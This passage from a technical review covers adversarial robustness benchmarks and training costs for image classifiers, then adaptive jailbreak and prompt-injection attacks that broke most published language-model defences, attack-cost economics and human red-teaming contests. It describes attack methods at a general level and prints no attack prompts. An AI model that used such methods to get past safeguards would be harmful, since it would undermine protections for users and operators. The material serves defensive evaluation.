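*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, using rankings that do not include AdvXL. The top model in those rankings has 62.1% robust accuracy and 78.8% clean accuracy on ImageNet. It uses MeanSparse, and the 62.1% is a plain AutoAttack score, so the true figure may be closer to the 59.6% that Wang and colleagues list for a network of the same design without MeanSparse.

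According to Bunzel, the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so the best published standings in 2026 are about two years old. Better models may exist that nobody has submitted. Robust models are also still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages are approximate because half of the comparisons across all the rankings had no figure for the same design and used a related one.

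None of the ten leading CIFAR-10 entries lists attacks from frozen source models or a generator as part of its training. Two of them use ensembles, but as the deployed classifier. LAS-AT, in 43rd place, is the highest entry that clearly involves a learned attacker, and its second network only chooses the settings for PGD. Jang and colleagues' generator-based defence is in 90th place, partly because they used a small network.

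The ranking is also unfair to defences that were not designed to resist white-box attacks. PubDef would score close to zero on it, despite its good results against transferred attacks. But the ranking casts further doubt on the 79.2% that Jiang and colleagues reported after combining their attacker with adversarial interpolation training, because adversarial interpolation training alone scores 36.5% under AutoAttack.

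### What each approach costs

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training is for gradients. In the earlier example of retraining in rounds, a developer trained for 100 epochs and attacked every image. Running a new 10-step attack for every batch took 1,100 passes through the network per training image.

Ensemble adversarial training with two frozen sources takes far fewer passes, about 135 per image. Computing and storing the two sources' gradients takes 2, and the updates take 100. The network being trained is the source a third of the time, which adds about 33.

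| Attacks used in training | Passes per training image |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Two frozen sources and the network itself, one step | 135 |
| 10-step attacks, renewed every 20 epochs | 150 |
| The network itself, one step | 200 |
| Image-fed generator, five steps per batch | At least 700 |
| The network itself, 10 steps | 1,100 |

The second row excludes training the frozen models. If the developer has to train both, the total rises by 200 passes to 335, still less than a third of the passes needed for 10-step training. The generator row excludes the computation inside the generator.

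The methods that need less computation do not give the same protection. Ensemble adversarial training left networks almost defenceless against white-box attacks, and one-step training can collapse. These methods can also fail only at larger perturbation budgets, which a test at the smallest budget would miss. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* tested "free" adversarial training, which saves computation by reusing gradients, on CIFAR-10 at four increasing budgets. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.2%, 28.0%, 0% and 0% with free training, compared with 47.0%, 33.3%, 22.3% and 11.5% with 10-step PGD training.

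AdvXL saves computation more safely by using weak attacks for most of the training and strong ones at the end. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on small images with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-size images with three-step attacks. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 52.5%, the same as with three-step attacks throughout, and training took half the computation.

### Adaptive attacks on language models

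Language-model defences have no standard test like AutoAttack, and developers often test them on a fixed collection of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including some that trained the model on stored attacks. For each defence, they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and adapted it to that defence. The attacks came from gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with over 500 human participants.

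The adapted attacks overcame most of the defences, usually with success rates above 90%, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to rule out scoring errors. The rates do not show which defence is best, because each defence was tested with the set-up from its original paper.

They also recommend including human attackers in such tests. Simple algorithms break image classifiers far better than people can, but human experts have often been better than automated methods at attacking language models. GPT-Red's lead over human attackers suggests that this may be changing.

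### Attackers with limited access and effort

One reply is that few real attackers resemble those in the study. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power, and some of their attacks use the model's parameters or output probabilities. An outsider may see only the final text and have a limited number of queries. Nasr and colleagues write that they did not aim to measure how hard each defence is to break.

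A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds independently with probability $p$, the expected cost of a success is $c/p$. At one cent per attempt, a defence that lowers the success rate from 50% to 1% raises the expected cost from two cents to one dollar. This might put off someone who wants a single harmful answer. It would matter less to someone who sends the same prompt injection to 10,000 email agents, because at a 1% success rate about 100 of the injections would still work.

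There is some evidence that defences have made models harder to break. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, describes the company's first public contest, held in September 2024, in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Participants broke the least protected models within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though skilled participants could usually break them within about a day. He says that models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people now have the skills to attack them. This is the impression of someone who sells security testing, not a controlled measurement. Part of the difficulty also comes from the more complicated set-up needed to test agents.

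Requiring more effort from attackers protects a model less when they can share what they find, because a jailbreak that took an expert a day may take the next person a minute to copy. Nasr and colleagues also object to treating a few days of computing time as security, since cryptography relies on computations that no existing technology could complete. A developer who claims only that attacks now take more effort should therefore report how the success rate grows with the number of queries and hours spent, and what access the attacker had.
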